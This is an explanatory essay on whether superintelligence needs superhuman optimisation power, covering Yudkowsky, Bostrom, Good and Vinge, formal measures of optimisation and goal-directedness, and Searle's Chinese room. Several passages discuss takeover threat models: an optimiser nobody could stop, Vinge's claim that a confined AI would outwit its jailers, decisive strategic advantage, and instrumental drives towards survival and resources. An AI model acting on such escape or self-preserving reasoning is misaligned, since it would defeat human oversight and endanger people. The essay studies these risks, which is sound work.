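# Whether superintelligence requires superhuman optimisation power, and why friendliness to humans would then matter

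## The argument and its background

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive tasks that matter. Optimisation power is the ability to push the world into states that rank high on some preference ordering. Since the 2000s, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have combined these ideas in an argument about what a superintelligence would have to be able to do and what would then happen to humans.

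The argument is that a machine could understand a great deal and still change very little. To change the world on a large scale, it must also be good at finding, among a vast number of possible actions, the few that lead to a particular kind of outcome. Machines can probably become far better at this than people are. The skill can produce bad outcomes as readily as good ones, so nobody can predict from a machine's capability alone which outcomes it will bring about. The more capable the machine, the more its goal matters, and past some point nobody could stop or correct it, so humans would have to live with the results of whatever goal it had.

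An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings, picks an action and registers the result. A chess program does this on a board, and a coding agent does it on a computer, editing files and running tests until the software works. Developers get most modern systems to behave as they do through training, rather than by writing the behaviour down line by line. They set up a scoring rule, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, so that the outputs score better.

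In this literature, a goal is the kind of outcome that a system's actions reliably push towards, and having one doesn't imply having feelings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had a goal in this sense, because an opponent could predict that it would win far more easily than they could predict its moves. Training shapes goals only indirectly, so a system may end up pursuing something that merely coincided with high scores.

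The argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligence needs strong optimisation power as well as conceptual understanding, the ability to model the world in concepts that support prediction, explanation and use in new situations.
2. Machines can reach optimisation power far above the human level.
3. Understanding alone does not settle what a system optimises for.
4. The stronger the optimisation, the more the choice of goal matters.
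5. Nobody could stop a strong enough optimiser, so its goal would decide the outcome.

If all five hold, how humans fare depends on how friendly a superintelligence is to them. The argument does not predict when superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky, who did the most to develop it, wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) that worrying about superintelligence did not mean expecting it soon.

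### Where the steps come from

The emphasis on optimisation goes back to *Optimization* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Yudkowsky called the notion of a powerful optimisation process necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He argued that it is sufficient because a machine that wiped out humanity would be just as deadly if critics called it mechanical and "not really intelligent", and necessary because an AI with little ability to steer events could not do much good or harm.

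Strictly, this ties optimisation power to large effects on the world. Someone might still call a system superintelligent if it answered every question brilliantly and did nothing else. Six weeks later, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky closed that gap by defining intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) did the same in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, and proposed replacing "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer". They added that such a machine need not have understanding in John Searle's sense. Searle, a philosopher, held that a computer can handle symbols correctly without grasping what they mean. The conceptual understanding in step 1 is more modest. It is a working model of the world, and it is hard to see how a machine could succeed in unfamiliar surroundings without one.

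The oldest source for the claim that machines can go far beyond the human level is Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design still better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no calculation for the figure. Yudkowsky's case relies more on how unremarkable the human level is. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he wrote that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human.

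In the same chapter, Yudkowsky separates ability from goals using what he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. Someone commits it by reasoning that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument gives no reason why the superintelligence would build them. Yudkowsky applied the point both to optimists who want to build a superintelligence because it could cure diseases and to pessimists who oppose building one because it could wipe us out. Both infer what a machine would do from what it could do. Muehlhauser and Helm attributed the mistake partly to people's high regard for intelligence, which they associate with honesty and modesty. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might turn out more moral than people, citing the lower criminality of people with high IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm replied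 that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the correlation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual name, the orthogonality thesis, to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

Yudkowsky argued that the goal matters more as optimisation gets stronger because "More powerful minds have bigger real-world impacts." Muehlhauser and Helm make the case at greater length with a thought experiment, the Golem Genie. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. Given the principle of maximising pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each reliving one pleasant moment. Told to minimise human suffering, a machine of similar power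 might painlessly kill everyone, since the dead do not suffer. A weak agent with the same principles would do roughly what a human utilitarian does. However, the example relies on the genie being literal as well as powerful, and whether a real AI would be so literal is a separate question.

Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter depends on the claim, which they attribute to "many researchers", that humans could not stop such a machine. Two decades earlier, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) had argued in *Technological Singularity* that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also thought it could not be confined, because a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would, over years of the prisoner's own time, find a way out. Both arguments are incomplete. Vinge argued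 by analogy, and Muehlhauser and Helm considered a single AI, leaving out for reasons of space the case where several develop at once and compete for years or decades. If rival systems could check one another, no single system's goals would necessarily determine the outcome. For its goals to prevail, one system would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that no one else could prevent it from doing as it pleased.

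### What counts as a superintelligence

Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition is broader in one respect, because "virtually all" allows a few gaps and Good's "all" does not. A forum essay, *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, shows why this matters with the example of a machine that far outdoes everyone at everything except fine cooking. Such a machine would not meet Good's definition but could still conquer the earth or cure cancer. The essay therefore treats Good's definition as sufficient but not necessary for a machine to be capable of transforming the human future. Its own criterion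 is whether the machine can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs.

Neither definition implies unlimited ability. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the right goals), asks that a superintelligence be either better than all humans by a significant margin, or as good as it is possible to be, in every cognitive domain. The second clause deals with games like noughts and crosses, where perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. The entry then makes "better than humans" precise in terms of plans. Suppose a superintelligence has a utility function *U*, meaning that it assigns numbers to outcomes which say how much better one is than another. If a human can find a plan π₁ with a higher expected utility than some plan π₀,

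E[*U* | π₁] > E[*U* | π₀],

then the human should not expect the machine to carry out π₀. It may not choose π₁ either, because there may be a third plan, better than both, that no human has thought of. In practice this rules out a common way of dismissing the danger, which is to imagine a superintelligence making a blunder that the person imagining it can see.

The definitions also differ in a way that bears on the last step of the argument. Good compared his machine with any one man. Arbital's standard for judgement and estimation is stricter, since a superintelligence should leave no predictable errors for any human *or group of humans* to exploit. A machine could pass Good's test by outthinking each person individually and still be unable to defeat a civilisation of eight billion people, with their institutions, weapons and accumulated knowledge.

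### Three meanings of "friendly"

In this debate, "friendly" can mean that a system wants what is good for humans, that it does what people tell it, or merely that it does no harm. A 2013 copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* uses two of these senses. Its opening sentence describes an AI with a positive rather than negative effect on humanity, while a later one defines friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans". Good had something closer to obedience in mind when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

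Yudkowsky added a technical use of "Friendly AI", written with a capital F, for the knowledge needed to build a powerful optimiser with a chosen target, and for the product of that knowledge, an AI created with specified motivations. "Specified" does not by itself mean good, so he distinguished two ways to fail. In a technical failure, the AI does not work as its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, it works as they intended but helps nobody, because they intended the wrong thing.

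The argument depends on the first ordinary meaning of friendliness, which is having goals whose pursuit, even by a very powerful system, is good for humans. If a superintelligence were merely obedient, the outcome would depend on the goals of whoever gave the orders and on how well the orders expressed them. The economist Bryan Caplan, answering Yudkowsky's own numbered version of the argument on Econlib (2016), found it plausible that some AIs would be "dangerously un-nice", but only because many governments would make them so on purpose. He thought this no more frightening than the un-nice governments that already exist. His reply is a good objection to treating obedience as enough for safety, but a weaker objection to step 5, because existing governments have rivals and subjects who can resist them.

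Harmlessness is not enough, for a different reason. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that even a single rule against harming humans can conflict with itself when every available action, including doing nothing, leads to some harm. And if a machine avoided harm by staying idle, how humans fare would depend on the next machine.

Wanting what is good for humans raises the question of who decides what is good. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, Yudkowsky insisted that the builders of a Friendly AI should not give it their own values, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. The AI should work out what the human species would coherently endorse after reflection, and adopt that. Hanson replied that a preference for this procedure is still Yudkowsky's preference, and that many people would regard an attempt to put the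 world under it as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that volunteering to divide a pie into equal shares is different from taking the whole pie. Both assumed that the choice would matter enormously, but they disagreed about whether anybody could make it on behalf of everyone else.

### The history in dates

According to Banks, Good was the main statistician in codebreaking teams at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, first under Alan Turing. His 1965 paper, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Later in the paper, he was less sure of such a machine's value. Taking an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, Good suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign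 is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Neither of them had a theory of optimisation. Yudkowsky supplied one in stages, beginning with the chapter on global risk, which he drafted in 2006 and Oxford University Press published in 2008. *Optimization* followed on 13 September 2008, and *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed expressing optimisation power in bits on 27 October. According to a later summary, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, published the next day, separated intelligence from raw optimisation power by accounting for the resources a system uses. By the end of the year Yudkowsky was debating with Hanson how suddenly a self-improving AI might pull ahead. MIRI published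 their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

In 2012 Muehlhauser published two chapters that brought the argument into academic philosophy. One, with Anna Salamon, surveyed the case for expecting an intelligence explosion. The other, with Helm, discussed what goals to give the resulting machine and concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify. Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind an AI whose programmers would write its goals into it as a utility function. They explicitly excluded the reinforcement learners of their day, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combined the separate parts of the argument in 2014 and added a long discussion of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

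Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. By then, developers were making the leading AI systems by training, and no one was writing a utility function into them. The book divides intelligence into prediction and steering. Muehlhauser and Helm had worried about what goal programmers should write into the machine, but Yudkowsky and Soares see the main difficulty as developers' inability to write the goal of a system they train.

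## How optimisation power is defined and measured

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power rests on how often things would have turned out at least as well without the optimiser. To calculate it, start with a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of those outcomes if the optimiser did nothing. Take the outcome that the optimiser achieved, and add up the default probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high, including that one. If the total is *p*, the optimisation power is

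OP = −log₂ *p*

and the unit is the bit. Each halving of *p* adds one bit, so a result that chance would match or beat one time in a million scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky took the logarithm because the raw probabilities are absurdly small. As he remarked in *Measuring Optimization Power*, it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

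*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with smaller numbers. Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely by default and somebody gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so *p* = 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. If an action could lead to several outcomes, its score is the average of their scores.

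Blind trial and error provides a useful benchmark. Imagine a process that draws 1,024 outcomes at random from the default distribution and keeps the best. If ties are rare enough to ignore, the value of *p* for a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It follows that −ln *p* behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random after one minute on average. The best of *n* draws has the smallest *p*, so it corresponds to the last of *n* such alarms. The first alarm takes 1/*n* of a minute on average, the next takes a further 1/(*n* − 1), and so on, up to a full minute for the last one left. The total is the harmonic number

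H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

and dividing by ln 2 converts it into bits. For 1,024 draws, H_n is about 7.51 and the average score is about 10.8 bits. Doubling the number of draws adds roughly one more bit. A single random draw averages 1.44 bits, so a low score is no evidence that anything was optimising.

The number of bits does not depend on the stakes. Yudkowsky imagines a switch whose position decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely, setting the switch correctly takes one bit, whereas putting a shuffled pack of cards in order takes about 226.

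The measure also requires knowing what the optimiser prefers. Otherwise, someone could look at thirty coin flips, claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, and credit it with 30 bits of optimisation. Robin Hanson argued more generally, in reply to Yudkowsky, that we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something unless we restrict the preferences we consider. Yudkowsky answered with a test based on message length: attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile only if stating the goal, and how good the system is at reaching it, shortens the full description of what happens. Stating the goal for the coin flips takes 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter.

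### Wealth, trials and efficiency

Hanson also objected that wealth and power let people achieve things that would otherwise be unlikely. A billionaire, for example, can have a house built on a particular hill. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since the buyer of a phone pays for the thinking of the engineers who designed it. This argument works less well for the house on the hill than for the phone. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence should be measured by dividing the bits by the resources used, not by the raw number of bits.

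One complaint about the measure is that if it ignores the number of trials, the highest score usually goes to exhaustive search, which checks every possibility in turn and needs no intelligence. A defender of the measure, in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), answered that exhaustive search wins only if it has unlimited time. A process that tried a billion random possibilities every second for a year would average about 56 bits, and reaching 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years. The score therefore applies to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline, and not to an algorithm alone. This makes it useful for judging what a machine could do to the world, but less useful for comparing two designs, because the one with the faster computer may win even if it is crude.

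Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. He could therefore call natural selection stupid by human standards, even though human engineers cannot yet build a butterfly, because the engineers use far less time and material. But simple division gives odd results. Suppose one program reaches 40 bits with a trillion operations and another reaches 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, yet a random search would need about a trillion times as many tries to reach 80 bits as to reach 40, so the second program is almost certainly doing something much cleverer. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when Hanson pressed him, and was prepared to settle for an ordering, in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

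A measure that divides by resources used must also specify which resource. Several recent proposals, reviewed in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), use energy. For example, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes "empowerment per joule". Empowerment is the amount of control an agent has over what it will later observe. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of *N* distinguishable results has log₂ *N* bits of it. Calculating empowerment doesn't require knowing the agent's preferences, but it measures the options available to the agent, not what the agent does with them. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) fix the computing budget and the set of tasks in advance, instead of dividing by the computing used. They rate a system by how few extra bits someone would need, with the system's help, to reconstruct a target such as a sequence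 of chess moves or a protein.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation". He includes "cross-domain" because a chess engine could count as highly intelligent if efficiency were the only criterion. An optimiser that is strong in only one domain is helpless against an opponent who acts outside it, such as by unplugging the computer. A general optimiser has to cope with domains that nobody prepared it for.

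### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for intelligence that included the requirement of range but not efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They considered efficiency a worthy goal for engineers but not part of what intelligence means.

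In their set-up an agent π interacts with an environment μ. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward, and the rewards can never add up to more than 1. The agent's value in that environment, V, is the total reward it can expect. Universal intelligence is a weighted sum of these values over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

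K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can do only one rather complicated thing. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

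Υ cannot be computed, partly because it covers infinitely many environments, but mainly because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, including some that are still running and may never stop. No general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by testing agents on randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical test on that basis in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

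Approximations still depend on a reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Legg and Hutter knew that changing it could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent ones. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of machine can make AIXI, the theoretically perfect agent, score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or make any given computable way of behaving score arbitrarily close to the maximum. It is reasonable to exclude such contrived machines, but the ranking then depends partly on a judgement about which languages are natural. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor itself.

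The two measures also treat goals and luck differently. Yudkowsky scores a system against its own preferences, which an observer has to infer. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the environment supplies the rewards, so the formula describes how well an agent could pursue whatever goal it was given. The formula also uses expected reward, so it does not credit lucky outcomes. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. The player does not know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern may say no to that note and survive. That player gets the better outcome, but saying yes was the intelligent choice given what anyone could have known.

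### Bostrom's different use of the term

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "optimisation power" for something else, the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If recalcitrance and optimisation power, the effort applied to improving the system, both stay constant, intelligence rises at a constant rate. If recalcitrance stays constant but the system takes over its own design work, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence, then intelligence grows exponentially.

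Yudkowsky uses "optimisation power" to describe what an optimiser achieves, while Bostrom uses it to describe an input to a project. A thousand engineers may therefore apply a great deal of optimisation power, in Bostrom's sense, to a machine that does not yet have any in Yudkowsky's sense.

Bostrom's equation has no units. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), a forum essay, objects that Bostrom defines optimization power only through recalcitrance and the rate of change, which are equally vague, and calls the result "an empty definition". The objection is fair for anyone who wants to calculate with the equation, because any observed rate of progress fits some combination of high effort and high recalcitrance. But according to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Bostrom offered his equations only as illustrations and called it a simplification to treat intelligence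 as one-dimensional. One of his growth curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but it assumes constant recalcitrance, and he says this assumption would fail as the system neared the physical limits of information processing.

### Which default, and how hard was it?

The most serious objections to Yudkowsky's measure concern the default distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we just count possible states of the world, getting a taco may score the same in both places. For the scores to differ, we need a default distribution that makes tacos rarer in deserts, and the commenter argued that finding the right distribution is more or less the whole problem. To find it, we would have to know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is what we were meant to learn from the measure.

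Another commenter objected that probabilities depend on what the observer knows. If I understand a program completely, its output no longer surprises me, so it would seem to stop being an optimiser. The reply was that we ask how surprising the result would be *if no optimiser were present*, and someone who knows exactly how the optimiser works can still ask that. This seems right, but it leaves open what we should assume would happen without the optimiser. Two people who make different assumptions will get different scores for the same event, and neither is necessarily wrong.

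The same discussion gives the example of two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first seems to score vastly more bits. Stating the default, meaning what would have happened without the optimiser, resolves much of this puzzle. If someone would otherwise have pressed a button at random, choosing the better one scores 1 bit and choosing the taco scores 0. The score is enormous only if the default is a world without such buttons, and it then includes the achievement of whoever built them.

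Comparing two mathematical tasks raises a harder problem for the measure. In one, a program has to find the number which, added to a given number, makes a given total. In the other, it has to find settings of many true-or-false variables that make a long logical formula true, and nobody knows a method for this that is fast in every case. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* observed that we can give a random guess the same chance of success in both tasks. A pocket calculator would then score as many bits as a machine that can solve a huge class of hard problems. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that bits measure how small the target is, while effort depends on who is searching, because one mind may solve a problem with a short program when another can't solve it at all. In his view, people find subtraction unimpressive because they already know the method. His reply preserves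 the definition, but it means that bits on a single task reveal little about a system's ability. Testing whether the system still succeeds when the task changes would reveal more.

Bits are also an awkward measure of evidence. If we knew that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence that there was no optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only one time in 1,024. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more or less likely the actual result is with an optimiser than without one.

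### Taking account of how much better

A preference ordering ranks outcomes without showing how much better one is than another, so a high score may reflect a tiny improvement. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but barely any better, and concludes that such an AI "is not one to fear". Defenders of the measure replied that the small improvement reflects the problem rather than a fault in the measure. If half of all possible plans have at least a 99 per cent chance of success, one bit is enough to find such a plan, and a hundred more bits can add at most one percentage point.

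MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that uses a utility function to account for how far apart outcomes are in value. But the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If utilities are measured from the worst outcome, adding a catastrophe with zero probability to the list of outcomes can change the score. They also examined John Wentworth's method, which converts utilities into probabilities. It adds one bit for each extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the number of bits even though the preferences are the same.

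In *Optimisation Measures* (2023) they took a more systematic approach and wrote down what a good measure should do. They had six formal requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should not change the score.
- Adding the same number to every utility should not change it either.
- The score should be zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
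- An action with higher expected utility should get a higher score.
- The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes.

They proved that a measure meets all six only if it is expected utility in a standard form, with the default set to zero and some rule for choosing the unit. For example, one can pick two reference outcomes, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and write

OP = (E[*u* | action] − E[*u* | default]) / |*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₂)|

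The measure reduces to utility mainly because of the last two requirements. The sixth makes a gamble's score an average of fixed numbers attached to its outcomes, and the fifth makes those averages rank gambles exactly as expected utility does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike in this way can differ only in their zero and their unit, so the numbers attached to the outcomes are just the utilities again. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had hoped for a new quantity that would do for optimisation what Claude Shannon's "information" did for communication, but these requirements did not give them one. They left open whether a subtler choice of unit might still prove interesting.

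Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six criteria, and a small example shows why it fails the fifth. Suppose the worst of three outcomes has utility 0, the middle one 9 and the best 10, with default probabilities of 1/2, 511/1,024 and 1/1,024. An action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 1 bit and has an expected utility of 9. A coin toss between the best and the worst averages 5 bits and has an expected utility of 5. The coin toss scores higher because the best outcome is so rare by default, even though the other action reliably produces a good outcome.

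That may not be a failing. A commenter compared taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, the fifth requirement gives it the higher score, although the robbery may be much harder to carry out. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. One side has in mind how difficult a result is and the other how desirable it is, and no single number can measure both.

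Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in the field, proposed giving up the sixth requirement. His measure starts from a notion of disturbance, meaning how far an action shifts the probabilities away from the default, whether for better or worse. The optimisation power of an action is then the *least* disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well:

OP = min D(*r* ‖ default), over all distributions *r* with E[*u* | *r*] ≥ E[*u* | action]

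D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which can also be measured in bits. If an action causes a large disturbance to achieve something that a small one would have achieved, it gets credit only for the small one. If an action makes things worse than the default, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the least disturbance needed to get back to the default.

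Garrabrant's measure gives the second best of eight outcomes at most 2 bits. An even split between the top two outcomes is at least as good as getting the second best for certain, and it is 2 bits away from the default. If the best outcome is far better than the rest, a slight tilt towards it would be just as good, so the score is lower. The same reasoning shows that, for any outcome achieved with certainty, Garrabrant's score never exceeds Yudkowsky's. His proposal meets the other five requirements and reflects how much better one outcome is than another, without depending on the unit of utility. However, it can only score an action's whole spread of results and cannot break that score down into scores for single outcomes. It also still needs a default distribution, so the taco in the desert remains a problem.

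### Measures of goal-directedness

Since 2024, most of the formal work has addressed the related question of how far a system's behaviour is directed at a goal at all. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call a system goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function helps predict what it does. They build a family of model agents, ranging from ones that act at random to ones that always choose the best action, each as random as its level of success allows. They then find the model agent that best predicts the real system and measure how much better it predicts than chance.

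In the running example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores about 0.28 bits. One that always goes towards it scores 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away, because that behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. In a small simulated world, the score of the best possible behaviour fell as the experimenters enlarged the area that counted as the goal, just as hitting a larger target earns fewer bits on Yudkowsky's measure.

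Measured goal-directedness depends heavily on which variables one examines. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it outputs would be uninformative. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system. For example, a mouse's behaviour may fit wanting this piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or just wanting to stop being hungry. This is another form of the default-distribution objection, since in both cases the number depends on how an observer chooses to describe the situation. The numbers can still be useful, because a description that keeps predicting behaviour in new situations deserves some trust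 even if other descriptions also fit.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate what a system is able to do from how much of that ability it uses. Their formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the system's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the best result that its abilities allow. They estimated R_c by testing the component skills separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights the model could measure only roughly. Most of the models they tested, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of 1, often because they took fewer measurements within the larger task than when measuring was all they had to do. A feeble system that does its best scores 1, so GD is not a measure of power. Rearranged, though, the formula splits a system's gain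 over chance into two factors, the gain its abilities would permit and the share of it that the system realises.

Other proposals differ in what they take as evidence. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many goals that give rewards only rarely. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate mazes and examined both its behaviour and its internal activity. The model always fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way. With no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. The researchers could also decode a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. However, they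 write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

Some theorists do not use a unit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents optimising power by a number *k* that must satisfy only a few conditions. At *k* = 0 the default distribution is unchanged, raising *k* never lowers the expected value of the target, and as *k* grows without limit that value approaches the highest possible. These conditions are enough to prove theorems about what happens as optimisation gets stronger, but they do not determine *k* for any actual machine or establish whether *k* = 5 for one optimiser corresponds to *k* = 5 for another.

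### What "superhuman" can mean without an agreed scale

There is no agreed scale for optimisation power, so a statement such as "this machine has a thousand times the optimisation power of a human" has no definite meaning. A comparison on a single task can still be exact if both sides are measured against the same preference ordering and default distribution, and have the same time and resources. If the best human team reaches 20 bits and a machine reaches 30, a random draw from the default distribution would equal or beat the machine's result 1,024 times less often than the team's. This does not mean that the machine's result is 1,024 times better, or that the machine is 1,024 times cleverer.

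Bits of optimisation are not comparable across tasks, because 30 bits in protein design and 30 bits in courtroom argument are measured against different defaults. We can say that one system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task that matters and much better on many. Some pairs of systems can't be ranked this way, because each is better at something. Superhuman optimisation power then means reliably getting results that people could not get with the same time and resources, on nearly all the tasks that matter. Step 2 of the argument requires only this, and we can gather evidence for it one task at a time.

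Step 5, the claim that nobody could stop a strong enough optimiser, needs a different comparison. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggested putting several optimisers in a room and seeing whose goal the final state of the room best fits. This contest doesn't require counting bits or choosing a default distribution, but its result depends on what each side starts with. A machine could outdo people at every task on equal terms and still lose the contest if people began with control of its power supply.

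## How conceptual understanding differs from optimisation

A score in bits measures how rare a result would have been by default, not whether the system that achieved it knew anything about the world. Step 1 of the argument requires conceptual understanding as well as optimisation power, so the meaning of "understanding" matters. Writers in this debate use the word in at least three ways.

### Three senses of understanding

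Understanding something, in the thinnest sense, means predicting it accurately. Someone with a tide table can give the time of high water at Dover to the minute, and by this standard understands Dover's tides. But the table is useless at a harbour it does not list, and its owner may not know that the moon affects tides.

A richer sense of intelligence requires concepts that a system can apply in new situations. Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, calls this ability a "conceptual-linguistic faculty". For Jilk, a concept is a word joined to "semantic contents", the graded and overlapping impressions that experience leaves behind. Seeing a bank brings up the word "bank", and hearing the word brings up some impressions of banks. Depending on the context, either may also bring up other things, such as a mortgage statement or the echo in a marble lobby. People can also use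 concepts to simulate the results of an action, or treat words as bare symbols, as they do in logic.

The concepts must be grounded, meaning they refer to things in the world. Jilk's example is the speed of light, which appears in many physics equations. To use it in a new way, a machine would have to connect the word "light" with lightning, fire and reflections, recognise the instruments that measure light, and tell a physics text from a poem. Older programs such as Cyc could not do this because they connected symbols only to other symbols. Jilk judged in 2017 that no AI had this ability. Large language models have since passed some of the tests Jilk proposed, such as whether a word's associations vary in strength and change with context.

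John Searle meant something different again by understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions about a story, written in Chinese, and he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without knowing what any of the symbols mean. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so, like an adding machine, it understands "exactly nothing". Some critics replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, work outdoors and still understand no Chinese.

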